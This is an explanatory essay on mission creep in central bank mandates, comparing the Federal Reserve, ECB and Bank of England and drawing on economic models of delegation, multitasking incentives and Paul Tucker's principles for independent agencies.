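# Mission creep in central bank mandates and the principles for delegating to independent agencies

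## What a central bank mandate says, and what counts as mission creep

A central bank is the public institution that issues a currency and steers the interest rates for borrowing in it. The United States has the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the euro area has the European Central Bank (ECB), and the United Kingdom has the Bank of England. All three are independent agencies, which means they use their powers to pursue a set goal without taking day-to-day orders from ministers or legislators. An agency's mandate is the set of goals and powers that the law gives it. For central banks, the most important goal is usually price stability, meaning low and steady inflation.

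Since the 2008 financial crisis, politicians, campaigners and some central bankers have looked to central banks for help with climate change, inequality, housing and growth. Critics call this mission creep, meaning an agency's pursuit of goals its legislature did not clearly give it, whether on its own initiative or under outside pressure. The charge is serious because voters cannot remove central bankers, and hard to settle because mandates use vague words such as "stability". The same difficulty arises in designing any new independent agency, such as a public supervisor of systemic risk from AI agents (AI systems that act toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction).

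### What a central bank does

A central bank's main tool is the short-term interest rate. Commercial banks hold accounts at the central bank, and the rate on that money affects what households and firms pay on mortgages and loans. When the central bank raises the rate, people borrow and spend less, firms find it harder to raise prices, and inflation slows after a lag. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect and tends to raise employment. Wong and Woods noted in a July 2026 radio report, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh isn't as focused on employment*, that the Fed cannot use interest rates to boost one specific group of workers.

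Interest rates cannot fall much below zero, so in a deep slump central banks turn to asset purchases, also called quantitative easing. The central bank creates money and buys bonds with it, mostly government bonds. This raises bond prices, which is the same as lowering long-term interest rates. The Bank of England's holdings peaked at £894.9bn in January 2022 and still stood at £482.4bn in November 2026, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England and chancellor cut asset purchase facility ceiling to £482.4bn* (2026), and the Treasury has indemnified the scheme since 2009, so the public bears any losses. The central bank also has to decide whose bonds to buy, a choice it does not face when it sets a single interest rate.

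A sound bank can fail if its depositors all want their money on the same day, because it cannot turn its loans into cash quickly enough. In such an emergency, the central bank lends to it against collateral to stop the run. The Fed was originally created to prevent panics, according to Money and Banking's *A primer on central bank independence* (2015). Legislatures watch this emergency lending power closely. Congress restricted the Fed's use of it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Mishkin (2018), an economist at Columbia University, listed among the signs of political pressure on the Fed.

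Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, checking that each holds enough capital and cash to survive losses. After 2008 several governments added macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the safety of the whole financial system. In 2013 the British government created the Financial Policy Committee for this purpose inside the Bank of England, alongside the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. In *Getting the right directions*, a speech he gave as a member of the rate-setting committee, Taylor concluded that when objectives multiply, the tools and the governance have to change too.

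### Who sets the goal and who picks the means

"Independent" can mean two things, and Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, separated them. A central bank with goal independence chooses what to aim at. A central bank with instrument independence chooses how to get there, once others have set the aim. Mishkin holds that in a democracy a central bank should, if possible, have its goals set for it, while it keeps control of its instruments. (The usual reason for granting even that much is that politicians facing an election are tempted to keep borrowing too cheap.)

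The line between setting the goal and setting interest rates is less clear than it looks, because someone has to turn the statute's "stable prices" into a number, and whoever does so partly sets the goal. The Fed and the ECB choose their own number, but in Britain the finance minister chooses it, which is why Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, class the Bank as goal dependent. They add that its Governor told a House of Lords committee in the 1990s that the rate-setters preferred the government to choose the target.

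### Three mandates side by side

| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Federal Reserve Act, section 2A (1977) | Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | Bank of England Act 1998, section 11 |
| Goals | "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" | Price stability; support for "the general economic policies in the Union" | Price stability; support for the government's economic policy, including growth and employment |
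| Ranking | None | Price stability first, the rest "without prejudice" to it | Price stability first, the rest "subject to that" |
| Who defines price stability | The Fed | The ECB | The Treasury, every year |
| Loosest words | "maximum employment" | "general economic policies" | "economic policy" |
| Route to a new goal | Act of Congress | Treaty change | Act of Parliament, or a Treasury letter within the existing Act |

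Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* requires the Fed to keep the growth of money and credit in line with what the economy can produce. The three goals usually cited as its mandate, maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, are the purpose of that duty. Congress settled on this wording after considering a much more definite proposal. Richmond Fed (2011) recounts that Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, government jobs to make up any gap, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy. In Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, the Fed explains the name "dual mandate" by arguing that moderate long-term rates follow once jobs are plentiful and prices are stable.

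The Fed's statutory mandate does not rank employment against prices or set a figure for either. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, says the mandate leaves the Fed discretion over how to interpret both. The Fed first adopted a public statement of its interpretation in January 2012, and its *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) again equated stable prices with inflation of 2% a year. It has no such figure for employment, and Wong and Woods report that maximum employment cannot really be measured. Two Fed chairs could therefore pursue quite different policies under the same mandate without either breaking the law.

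EUR-Lex's *Article 127* (2016) makes price stability the ECB's primary objective. The bank must also support general economic policies in the EU, but only where this does not harm price stability. This secondary objective is broad, because the support must contribute to the Union's aims in Article 3 of its founding treaty, which range from full employment to protection of the environment. *Article 127* also requires the bank to respect "the principle of an open market economy with free competition". No one has the job of telling the bank which policies to support first. Another article forbids it to take instructions from any government or EU body, and changing the text requires every member state to agree. Salib and Ghazaleh note that some scholars would like the ECB to receive something like the British letter.

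Gordon Brown, the Chancellor who gave the Bank of England its independence, said he had meant its objectives to match the Fed's. As drafted, they were much closer to the ECB's. The British addition is a letter from the Treasury, which under section 12 of the 1998 Act (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998) may specify both what price stability consists of and what the government's economic policy is. The Treasury must do so at least once in every year counted from 1 June, according to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*. This sets the Bank's remit, the scope of its task including any instructions the government issues under the law. ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) reported that the Bank told MPs other countries review remits perhaps every five years.

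John Healey, the current Chancellor, sent the latest letter on 28 October 2026, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). He kept the target at 2% consumer price inflation and confirmed that it is symmetric, as in earlier letters, so inflation below 2% counts as a miss just as inflation above it does. ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026) reports that he described the government's economic aim as "broad-based and resilient growth". If inflation strays more than one percentage point from target, the Governor must write an open letter explaining why inflation moved, what the committee is doing, how long inflation should take to return to target, and what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output (HM Treasury, *HMT open letters*). The Governor wrote one in 2026 after inflation reached 3.3% in March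 (Bank of England, 2026).

Legislators and the public can check for themselves whether Britain is meeting its price stability objective. When inflation rises above 3%, the Governor must explain why but does not have to resign, because energy prices can push it that high without any error by the committee.

Even a ranked mandate leaves a central bank some discretion. In practice, the British committee weighs growth and jobs when it decides how fast to bring inflation down. A strict ranking would require it to ignore them until inflation was back at 2%. Taylor says the government clarified this trade-off in the remit in 2013. Salib and Ghazaleh therefore think the Bank and the Fed differ less than the texts of their mandates suggest. They also point out that British law does not define "monetary policy". In 1997 an opposition MP warned that judges might end up deciding what the phrase covered.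 The minister answered that she did not believe a precise definition was possible, and that the committee's job went "much wider than simply setting interest rates".

### Five things people call mission creep

With this much open wording, a central bank's task can widen in several ways, and the same accusation gets attached to all of them:

- the legislature adds a goal;
- the government adds one by letter;
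- the agency rereads an old word;
- the agency uses an old tool for a new end;
- officials speak or publish on matters outside their task.

On a strict definition, what matters is who chose the goal and whether the agency used its powers to pursue it.

A goal that the legislature adds is never mission creep. New Zealand put maximum employment on a par with price stability in 2019, then returned to price stability alone after a change of government in 2023. Elected politicians made both decisions in public and by statute. Such changes can still be unwise. Dimitri Demekas argues in OMFIF's *2008 is a cautionary tale for climate crisis* that cutting emissions redistributes too much across society for any technocratic agency to be responsible for it, even if its mandate is rewritten.

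Whether a goal set by a minister's letter counts as mission creep depends on whether the legislature authorized the minister to set it. In Britain it did. The Treasury's November 2024 letter to the Bank of England's rate-setters included energy security and net zero emissions among the policies the Bank should support. Healey used a stronger verb in a letter to the Financial Policy Committee, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), writing that the committee "should target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability". The Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) treats this as guidance for the committee's work, not as a new lending limit.

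None of that is mission creep, because Parliament authorised ministers to fill in the secondary objective. But the arrangement lets ministers add goals easily. Home ownership, for example, became a concern of the body responsible for financial stability through a letter, without a vote. Salib and Ghazaleh record calls for Parliament to oversee the process more closely. The same letter sent to the ECB would have no legal force, and if the ECB acted on it, that would be mission creep in response to outside pressure.

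Mission creep is hardest to judge when a central bank reinterprets the existing wording of its mandate. In 2020 the Fed stopped treating "deviations" of employment from its maximum as the problem and began to refer to "shortfalls". Very low unemployment had been a reason in itself to raise rates, but after the change only a lack of jobs counted as a problem. Jerome Powell, then Fed chair, explained that a tight labour market helps low-income communities and ethnic minorities. *Central banking’s brave new world*, an opinion article from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, described the Fed as joining an anti-poverty effort but judged this arguably within its mandate.

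That seems right, because the Fed was still aiming at employment, the goal Congress had named, and the law had left the measure to it. Reinterpreting a word in a mandate becomes mission creep when the word is used to justify a goal that the legislators who voted for it would not recognise, and reasonable people will disagree about when that happens. A central bank can also read an open-ended word more narrowly. In June 2026, under its new chair Kevin Warsh, the Fed issued a policy statement that mentioned the dual mandate but dropped the explicit reference to maximum employment, as Wong and Woods reported. If a central bank stopped pursuing a goal its legislature had assigned, that would be neglect rather than mission creep, and it would need a different remedy.

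Under the strict definition, mission creep most often means using an old tool for a new end, not a new tool for an old one. Quantitative easing was new to the Bank of England in 2009, but the Bank used it to meet its inflation target, and the 1998 Act does not specify instruments. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in the 2018 *Weiss* case, judging whether a measure was monetary policy chiefly by its objective. By contrast, choosing which bonds to buy by the issuer's carbon emissions, as some ECB officials have suggested, would use an old tool for an arguably new end. The economist John Cochrane accused the ECB of mission creep of its own making. Bruegel's article was gentler because EU treaties are so hard to amend, but it too preferred an explicit change to the mandate. A fair rule is that an agency's action is mission creep if the agency would have acted differently without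 the new end and the law does not clearly supply that end. The two sides disagree about whether a general duty to "support" policy supplies it clearly enough.

Public comments on matters outside the mandate are the weakest ground for a charge of mission creep. The World Economic Forum's *'Guardians of stability'* (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said at Davos in January 2026 that governments must also pursue fiscal policy and reforms. Her remark exercised no power over any government. Such comments may be unwise, however. Mishkin complained in 2018 that President Trump had broken the custom that presidents do not comment on current monetary policy, and central bankers who lecture ministers on budgets weaken their own claim to such restraint. Hints about future interest rates are different because they move markets. A governor who implied that rates would depend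 on a particular tax reform would be using a policy tool, and the rule for old tools and new ends would apply.

### An invented case: bonds and apprentices

Suppose a central bank has a mandate like the Bank of England's, with price stability first and support for the government's economic policy second. It is buying company bonds to lower long-term interest rates, then announces that it will buy only the bonds of firms that train apprentices. Those firms can now borrow more cheaply than their rivals.

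There would be no mission creep if the legislature had passed a law telling the bank to favour firms that train apprentices, or if the bank's governor had merely praised apprenticeships in a speech. Such a law might still be poor policy, because small firms that train apprentices rarely issue bonds and would get nothing. If the finance minister had listed skills in the yearly letter, the bank would have a legal basis for considering them, provided that the narrower range of bonds did not weaken the bank's effect on inflation. The bank would have to show that it had checked this first, and the letter would not oblige it to use this tool.

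If nobody asked the bank to do this, it is mission creep on the strict definition. The bank might argue that its main goal covers the policy, because more apprentices mean more skilled workers, fewer shortages and, ten years on, lower inflation. That may be true, but the same argument would justify buying the bonds of firms that build roads, run nurseries or insulate houses. It puts no limit on the bank, and a reading of "price stability" with no limit cannot be one the legislature clearly gave.

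The bank's better defence is its secondary objective. The law requires it to support government policy, and the government has an apprenticeship policy, so ignoring all such policies would arguably breach the mandate too. Critics can reply that the government has dozens of policies and the bank picked this one. Picking among them is choosing a goal, which instrument independence leaves to others. The bank could avoid the charge of mission creep by asking the minister to choose, at least where the law allows the minister to answer. The ECB has no minister it may ask, so it needs this defence more, and the defence is harder to dismiss.

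## The commitment argument for delegation, and why extra goals weaken it

Under instrument independence, voters and ministers give up the power to overrule a central bank's day-to-day decisions. The main economic argument for this is that elected politicians cannot make a believable promise to keep inflation low, while officials with a narrow task can. Such a promise is a credible commitment, meaning that others can rely on it because it is hard to break later. The argument is much stronger for officials with few goals than for officials with many, for reasons beyond the legal trouble that the apprenticeship bonds would cause.

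### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon analysed it for monetary policy in 1983. Firms and workers set wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, wages buy less and labour is cheaper for firms, so they hire more people and produce more. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

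A textbook version of the argument needs only three numbers. Output rises by *a* points above its normal level for each point of surprise inflation. The policymaker would like output to be *k* points above normal, perhaps because an election is near or because taxes keep normal output lower than it could be. The weight the policymaker puts on inflation is *b*, so a high *b* means a strict policymaker. Once the public has formed its expectation πᵉ, the policymaker picks the inflation rate π that makes this loss as small as possible:

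L = (a(π − πᵉ) − k)² + bπ²

The first term is the squared gap between actual output and the output the policymaker wants. The second is the cost of inflation. The loss is smallest where

a(a(π − πᵉ) − k) + bπ = 0

The public understands the policymaker's position, so it expects the inflation that the policymaker will in fact choose. Setting πᵉ equal to π removes the surprise, and the equation reduces to

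π = ak/b

Economists call this the inflation bias. Output is at its normal level, because nobody was surprised, yet inflation is above zero.

Let a = 1, k = 2 and b = 0.5. Suppose a finance minister promises zero inflation and the public believes it. Keeping the promise leaves output 2 points short of what the minister wants, for a loss of 4. Raising inflation to 1.33% lifts output by 1.33 points and cuts the loss to 1.33, so the minister breaks the promise. A public that saw this coming would expect 1.33%, and the minister's best choice would then be 2.22%. Expected and actual inflation keep rising this way until both reach 4%, where the minister would see as much harm in a little more inflation as benefit in the extra output. The country ends up with 4% inflation, no extra output and a loss of 12, three times the loss from a kept promise.

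This can happen even when the minister is sensible and honest. Zero inflation was the best plan beforehand, but it stopped being the best once people had relied on it. This problem is called time inconsistency.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and then letting that person set policy without interference. If the banker's weight on inflation, b, is 4 instead of society's 0.5, inflation falls from 4% to 0.5%, and society gives up no output on average. Measured with society's weight, the loss falls from 12 to about 4.1.

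The strict banker does let output fall further when a bad shock hits. Suppose a jump in fuel prices would cut output by 3 points after firms and workers have settled wages. The policymaker can cushion the fall by letting inflation rise. With a = 1, a policymaker with weight *b* lets a share b/(1 + b) of the shock through to output and turns the rest into inflation. A banker who shared society's weight of 0.5 would let output fall by 1 point and inflation rise by 2 points, to 6%. The strict banker holds inflation to 1.1% but lets output fall by 2.4 points.

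With these numbers, the strict banker is better for society unless the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 4.9 points of output, which would be very large for a rich country. If it is 2 points, the best banker puts a weight of about 2.1 on inflation, which is higher than society's weight but lower than the strict banker's 4. This illustrates Rogoff's general result that society should want a banker stricter than itself, but not one who cares only about inflation. Carl Walsh later showed that a contract penalising the banker for inflation could, in theory, remove the bias without making the response to shocks worse.

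The formula also gives a reason to doubt the whole argument. If the central bank aims only at normal output, *k* is zero and there is no inflation bias, however lax the banker. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2004) acknowledges that Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, and others do not think time inconsistency is a major problem in monetary policy. If they are right, central banks have kept inflation low less because they are strict than because they do not try to push output above normal.

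But that makes the choice of goals more important. Any goal that low interest rates would serve pushes *k* up or *b* down. If politicians persuade the lax minister to aim 3 points above normal instead of 2, inflation rises from 4% to 6%. With the strict banker, it rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. Neither country gets any extra output. A central bank's interpretation of an existing goal matters in the same way. The Fed's *k* is zero if it takes "maximum employment" to mean the most the economy can sustain, but it has an inflation bias if it aims higher.

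Not every extra goal works this way. A central bank could choose which company bonds to buy by how many apprentices each company has without changing anyone's inflation expectations. Any harm from such a goal must come through the effort and attention of the officials who pursue it, and the inflation model does not include effort.

### Which tasks suit officials and which suit politicians

Alesina and Tabellini asked which of a government's tasks a society should give to elected politicians and which to unelected officials. Their model starts from a single task. The outcome y is the sum of the policymaker's ability θ and effort e:

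y = θ + e

Ability varies from person to person around a known average, with standard deviation σ. Society first decides who holds the task. The policymaker then chooses how hard to work, without yet knowing his or her own ability. Everyone sees the outcome, but nobody can tell how much of it came from ability and how much from effort, so any reward can depend only on the outcome.

Officials and politicians differ only in what they want. Officials want a reputation for ability, because it brings promotion, outside jobs or a place in history. Their peers judge ability by subtracting the effort they expected from the outcome. Each extra unit of effort therefore adds one unit to an official's reputation, and the official works until the burden of another unit would outweigh that gain.

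Politicians want re-election, and voters keep an incumbent if the outcome is at least as good as they would expect from an average challenger. Extra effort therefore helps a politician only if the outcome would otherwise have fallen short of that threshold and the effort lifts it there. The value of extra effort is 1/(σ√2π), the probability density at the threshold.

The model becomes more useful when luck also affects the outcome. Peers then give officials only partial credit. The value of effort to an official falls from 1 to the share of the variation in outcomes that ability explains:

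(variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

If ability and luck both have a variance of 1, the official's figure is 0.5 and the politician's is 0.28. These levels depend on how one scales the value of holding office, so only the changes are meaningful. If the standard deviation of ability doubles, the official's figure rises to 0.8 and the politician's falls to 0.18. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are better at tasks that need rare technical skill because they have a stronger reason to look gifted, but do not claim that they are more gifted.

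They also conclude that poor measurement is no reason to prefer politicians, since it weakens both politicians' and officials' incentives. Their own formulas support a stronger claim, that extra noise can shift the choice only toward the politician, because the official's incentive always falls faster. If the standard deviation of ability stays at 1 and that of luck rises from 1 to 3, the official's incentive falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the politician's from 0.28 to 0.13. This is a good argument for giving an independent agency a monitorable objective, meaning a goal stated so that legislators and the public can tell whether it has been met. However, fellow professionals judge officials, and they may read noisy results better than voters do.

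From this starting point, Alesina and Tabellini add complications one at a time and arrive at the following division.

| Feature of the task | Better holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success needs rare technical skill | Officials | They gain more from seeming able |
| The public may change its mind about the goal | Politicians | A fixed mission can leave officials working on the wrong thing |
| Short-term temptation undermines a long-term aim | Officials | Their mission can leave the tempting goal out |
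| A small organised group has a lot at stake | Officials, if the courts work well | Campaign donations are legal and bribes are not |
| Losers need compensation, or several policies must fit together | Politicians | They need the losers' votes |
| The main effect is to share out gains and losses | Politicians, in most cases | Nobody can write a fair sharing rule in advance |

The case that bears most directly on mandates is one where the public will probably want one policy next year but might want another. Officials follow a mission written beforehand, so they put all their effort into the likelier policy, and that effort is wasted if the public wants the other. Politicians wait to see what the public wants and then follow it. Alesina and Tabellini contrast foreign policy, where Americans' wishes changed after September 11, 2001, with monetary policy, where nearly everyone continues to want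 low inflation with some room to steady output. Their remedy for officials stuck with an outdated goal is the British arrangement, in which politicians set the mission.

In their treatment of time inconsistency, the problem comes from making one policymaker responsible for both unemployment and inflation. Because unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, that policymaker is tempted to create it. If the central bank answers only for inflation and the government only for unemployment, the bank gains nothing from surprise inflation. An ordinary official can run the bank as long as its mission is narrow, whereas Rogoff's solution needs someone with unusual preferences.

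Alesina and Tabellini illustrate the problem of distribution with a cake and three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Since those two are happy with their large slices, the politician can also bake a smaller cake without losing their votes. An official with orders to share equally would divide the cake more fairly and bake a larger one. But Alesina and Tabellini doubt that a legislature could write such orders for anything as complicated as a welfare state, and an official who shares out the cake arbitrarily is a greater risk to each voter than a politician who has to please a majority. They make the same point with a road. An official might build the best possible highway, but a politician would have a reason to compensate the people whose houses stand in its way. The published version, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*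 (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), reaches much the same division of tasks.

### What politicians choose to hand over

All this describes what a society would choose if it designed its institutions in advance, but it is politicians in office who decide what to delegate. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) asked what politicians would do if they cared only about re-election and the benefits of office. If voters are neutral toward risk, the incumbent wins half the time whatever he delegates, because voters expect a challenger to delegate in the same way. Politicians therefore hand over tasks that take hard work and bring them little benefit, and keep the tasks that bring them money or favours.

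Politicians also have a reason to hold several tasks at once. Voters cannot throw out a politician for failing at one task while keeping him for another, so he faces less pressure on each. In the model, a politician with two tasks has about 29% less incentive to work on each than a politician with one. If both tasks need exactly the same talent, the incentive on each falls by half.

Politicians are more willing to delegate risky tasks when voters dislike risk, because such voters punish bad luck more than they reward good luck, and an official can take the blame. Politicians never delegate the power to share out gains, because they use it to build coalitions. Where organised interests are involved, the decision to delegate depends on who is stronger. Politicians keep trade policy because rival industries compete for their favour, but may delegate the regulation of a single industry if its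 lobby is strong enough to keep the whole benefit for itself.

Both accounts support delegating monetary policy, which is technical and risky, but they differ on most other tasks. Governments do not hand taxes and spending to independent agencies, even though broken promises are at least as much of a problem there as with interest rates. Alesina and Tabellini's result depends on voters judging politicians only on the tasks they have kept. Alesina and Tabellini admit that their result can change if voters do not know who does what, or if voters can infer something about a politician's ability from how he designs institutions.

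If they are roughly right, some of the pressure for mission creep is easy to explain. A minister would like a central bank to share the blame for a difficult problem, as long as the minister keeps the budget that could solve it. The minister can arrange this with little effort by adding a goal to a yearly letter without adding a tool.

In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) conjectured that officials tend to refuse new tasks when they do not know whether they would be good at them, and he cited the many agencies that have turned down new assignments. If he is right, most mission creep would come from outside pressure. The ECB is a counterexample, because its own officials suggested choosing bonds by carbon emissions.

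### Why more goals mean weaker incentives

In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the simplest objection to extra goals. To hit several independent targets, a policymaker needs at least as many independent instruments. Suppose each one-point increase in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and raises the value of the currency by 3%. To lower inflation by one point, the central bank has to raise the rate by two points, which raises the currency by 6%. If the government wanted the currency to rise by 2%, no interest rate would meet both targets.

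The bank then needs a second tool, or an instruction about which target to miss. Central banks do have more than one tool, and a ranked mandate specifies which target to give up, so Tinbergen's rule is not an argument against second goals in themselves. Problems arise when the mandate is unranked and the bank has too few tools. Officials must then decide which target to sacrifice, which can easily become a distributional choice, one that mainly determines who gains and who loses.

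Even officials with a tool for every goal have limited attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a worker whose burden depends on total effort across all tasks, so the worker puts effort where the reward is highest. A teacher whose pay depends on tests of basic skills has a reason to skimp on higher-level thinking, which the tests don't measure, and a factory worker paid by the piece has a reason to neglect the machine. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks, every increase in the reward for that task takes effort away from the other. The employer may do best to offer weak rewards or to give the tasks to different people. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, interprets this research as advice to group tasks when their performance measures are of similar quality.

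Price stability and apprenticeships fail that test. Inflation figures come out every month, whereas a central bank's contribution to the number of skilled workers would show up years later, mixed with the effects of schools, taxes and the business cycle. A legislature that gives both jobs to one agency therefore cannot hold it firmly to account for both. If the legislature is strict about inflation, it can expect the agency to neglect apprenticeships, and to prevent that it would have to be less strict about inflation.

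Central bankers, however, are not paid by results. Tirole explained that few public servants are, because their agencies have many goals, nobody has said how much weight each should get, and some cannot be measured. They have to be motivated by their reputation rather than by bonuses. Economists call this motive "career concerns", and the standard model of it comes from Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), first circulated in 1982. Alesina and Tabellini borrowed it for the officials in their model, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, later relied on officials' care for their reputation in his principles for delegation.

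Tirole drew four conditions from Holmstrom's model. The people who can reward the official must be able to see the results; the results must help predict future performance; the official must care about the future; and earning a good reputation must not require too great a sacrifice. A central banker with one inflation target meets all four. Adding goals mainly makes the first two harder to meet.

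Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derived a general formula for how hard such an official will work. With a single task, and with equal variances of ability and luck, the next unit of effort is worth 1/2 to the official, as in Alesina and Tabellini's model. If the official instead has n tasks that all draw on the same ability, each with its own luck, peers judge that ability from n results, and a one-unit improvement in any one of them raises their estimate by only 1/(n + 1). If the cost of effort is half the square of total effort, the cost of the next unit equals the total so far, so the official stops when total effort reaches 1/(n + 1).

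| Number of tasks | Total effort | Effort per task, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/30 |

The official with five tasks does a third as much work in total as the official with one, and a fifteenth as much on each task. Peers judge the official with one task by a single result, so improving it does a lot for that official's reputation. When peers have five results to judge, improving one of them takes just as much effort but has little effect on reputation.

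These figures apply the formula from Part I to a simple case, and the richer multitask model in Part II may give different numbers. The fall in total effort also depends on all the tasks testing the same ability. If each task drew on a separate talent, and peers gave full credit for each talent, total effort would stay at 1/2 however many tasks there were, though an official with five tasks would still put only 1/10 into each.

 

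Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied the model to government agencies and found that pursuing multiple missions weakens officials' incentives. Specialised officials have stronger incentives, and a shared profession helps give an agency a sense of mission.

The damage is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders do not know which one the agency is pursuing. In Tirole's example, a student can work on mathematics or Latin, and universities cannot tell which the student chose. If the student passes Latin and fails mathematics, universities will guess that the student chose Latin, but they cannot be sure. The student gets less than full credit for the pass and less than full blame for the failure, and so has less reason to work at either. An official in the same position can excuse any bad result by saying that the agency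 was busy with something else.

The ECB's duty to support "the general economic policies in the Union" comes close to a fuzzy mission. Observers cannot tell in advance which policies the ECB will support, so they cannot judge afterwards whether it did the job well. Giving price stability priority limits the harm.

Extra goals can also change which goal officials pursue. Tirole showed that the expectations of an official's audience can be self-fulfilling. If employers judge government lawyers by the cases they win, the lawyers will try to win cases. Their choice of cases will then reveal little about their grasp of economics, so employers will be right to ignore it. Employers could just as easily come to judge lawyers by their choice of cases, and lawyers would then choose cases that show their grasp of economics. When a mandate has two goals, either may become the one officials are judged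 by, and a balance between them can be unstable. The profession may therefore end up choosing one goal even if the legislature wants both served.

Dewatripont and colleagues add that agencies with multiple missions receive less autonomy. On this view, a central bank that takes on more goals should expect to lose independence, because its principals can no longer rely on its concern for its reputation to keep it working. The ECB does not fit this prediction easily, since it has both a broad secondary objective and strong legal protection, though protection by treaty would not weaken quickly.

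### Goals that help each other, and goals that nobody measures

The arithmetic so far has assumed that work on one task does not help with another, but often it does. A central bank that supervises commercial banks learns which of them are weak, and this helps it decide whom to lend to in a panic. If separate agencies did these jobs, each would ignore the benefit to the other. Alesina and Tabellini's 2005 model includes such spillovers, and a politician who holds both tasks in that model works harder on the one that helps the other. Balmaceda's *Optimal Task Assignments* (2016) models a single project that depends on several tasks and either succeeds or fails. In that model, giving the tasks to one person usually beats splitting them up, though not for some complementary tasks.

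In the career-concerns example, an official with two tasks works harder than an official with one only if each unit of effort on the first task also improves the second by more than half a unit. With two tasks, each result moves the official's reputation by 1/3. If the second task improves by exactly half a unit, the effort raises the official's reputation by 1/3 + 1/6, or 1/2, the same as with a single task. Supervising banks and lending to them in a crisis might be linked that strongly. The apprenticeship goal would not be, because its benefit for inflation is small, uncertain and ten years away.

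Some goals are compatible only part of the time. When households suddenly spend less, inflation and employment fall together, and cutting interest rates helps both. When fuel prices jump, inflation rises as output falls, and the central bank has to choose, as Rogoff's strict banker did. Goals that are compatible in most years can look like one goal until they conflict, so the legislature should rank them beforehand even if it believes they are complementary.

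The other objection uses Holmstrom and Milgrom's logic to argue against narrow mandates. If officials work on what others can measure, a single measured goal will crowd out everything else. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Tirole quotes, found that agencies with a strong mission give "perfunctory attention" to anything outside it. Diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and fighter pilots look down on air transport. Critics of inflation targeting say central banks neglected financial stability in the same way before 2008.

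This is a serious objection, because narrowness causes the neglect. But it is a reason to give the neglected task to somebody, not necessarily to the same officials. If the rate-setters were also responsible for financial stability, the public could check one of their goals every month and the other only after a crisis, which is the arrangement Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against. Britain's separate Financial Policy Committee fits that logic. It can share information with the rate-setters, and each committee has its own record to defend.

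Separating the tasks does not make the hard one easy to measure. If luck has nine times the variance of ability, an official with only that task has an incentive of 0.1, compared with 0.5 when the variances are equal. A committee whose successes are crises that did not happen is probably closer to the lower figure. However narrow their mandate, its members will need another source of motivation and another check on their work.

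## Tucker's Principles for Delegation, one by one

The commitment argument explains what a country gains when unelected officials set interest rates, but not why its citizens should accept decisions from people they cannot vote out. Paul Tucker, who had worked at the Bank of England for 33 years, addressed that question in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. His Principles for Delegation are conditions that a legislature should meet before it insulates an agency from day-to-day politics.

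Tucker helped design the Bank's wider powers after the 2008 crisis, and he recalls that the Bank refused some that ministers offered. In Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, an interview about the book, he said the motive was partly self-interest, because a bank with too much power would eventually provoke Parliament into leaving it with less than it started with. But he and his colleagues also thought that a decent democracy should limit what an unelected body can do.

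### From elections to a goal people can check

Tucker's argument starts with elections. Every part of government fails eventually, sometimes badly enough to do lasting harm. Voters can then replace the politicians responsible, which lets them be furious with a government and still trust the system that produced it. They cannot replace a central banker or a regulator, so anger at those officials can turn into anger at the system. Tucker suspects that these officials' remoteness has already fed populism, though he does not claim to know how much.

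Legitimacy therefore matters to Tucker for practical as well as moral reasons. An authority is legitimate when the public accepts, for good reason, its right to decide, even while disagreeing with a decision. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture at Columbia University with the same title as the book, Tucker (2018) valued legitimacy because it helps a system of government survive its inevitable failures. An agency can obey the law and still lack legitimacy, because a legislature can create it lawfully and judges can stop its officials from acting arbitrarily while the public has no say in what the agency is for.

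Tucker agrees that the work of independent agencies needs experts, but this usual defence does not by itself justify independence, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a minister. For several years before 1997, the Bank of England published its advice on interest rates and its view of the economic outlook, and the Treasury set the rates.

An adviser cannot make a minister keep a promise. Tucker compares central banks with courts. A medieval king who both wrote the laws and judged the cases might sincerely promise to judge fairly, but in a close case nobody could tell whether he had. Independent judges solve that problem, and Tucker sees an independent central bank as a similar way to make a promise of low inflation credible.

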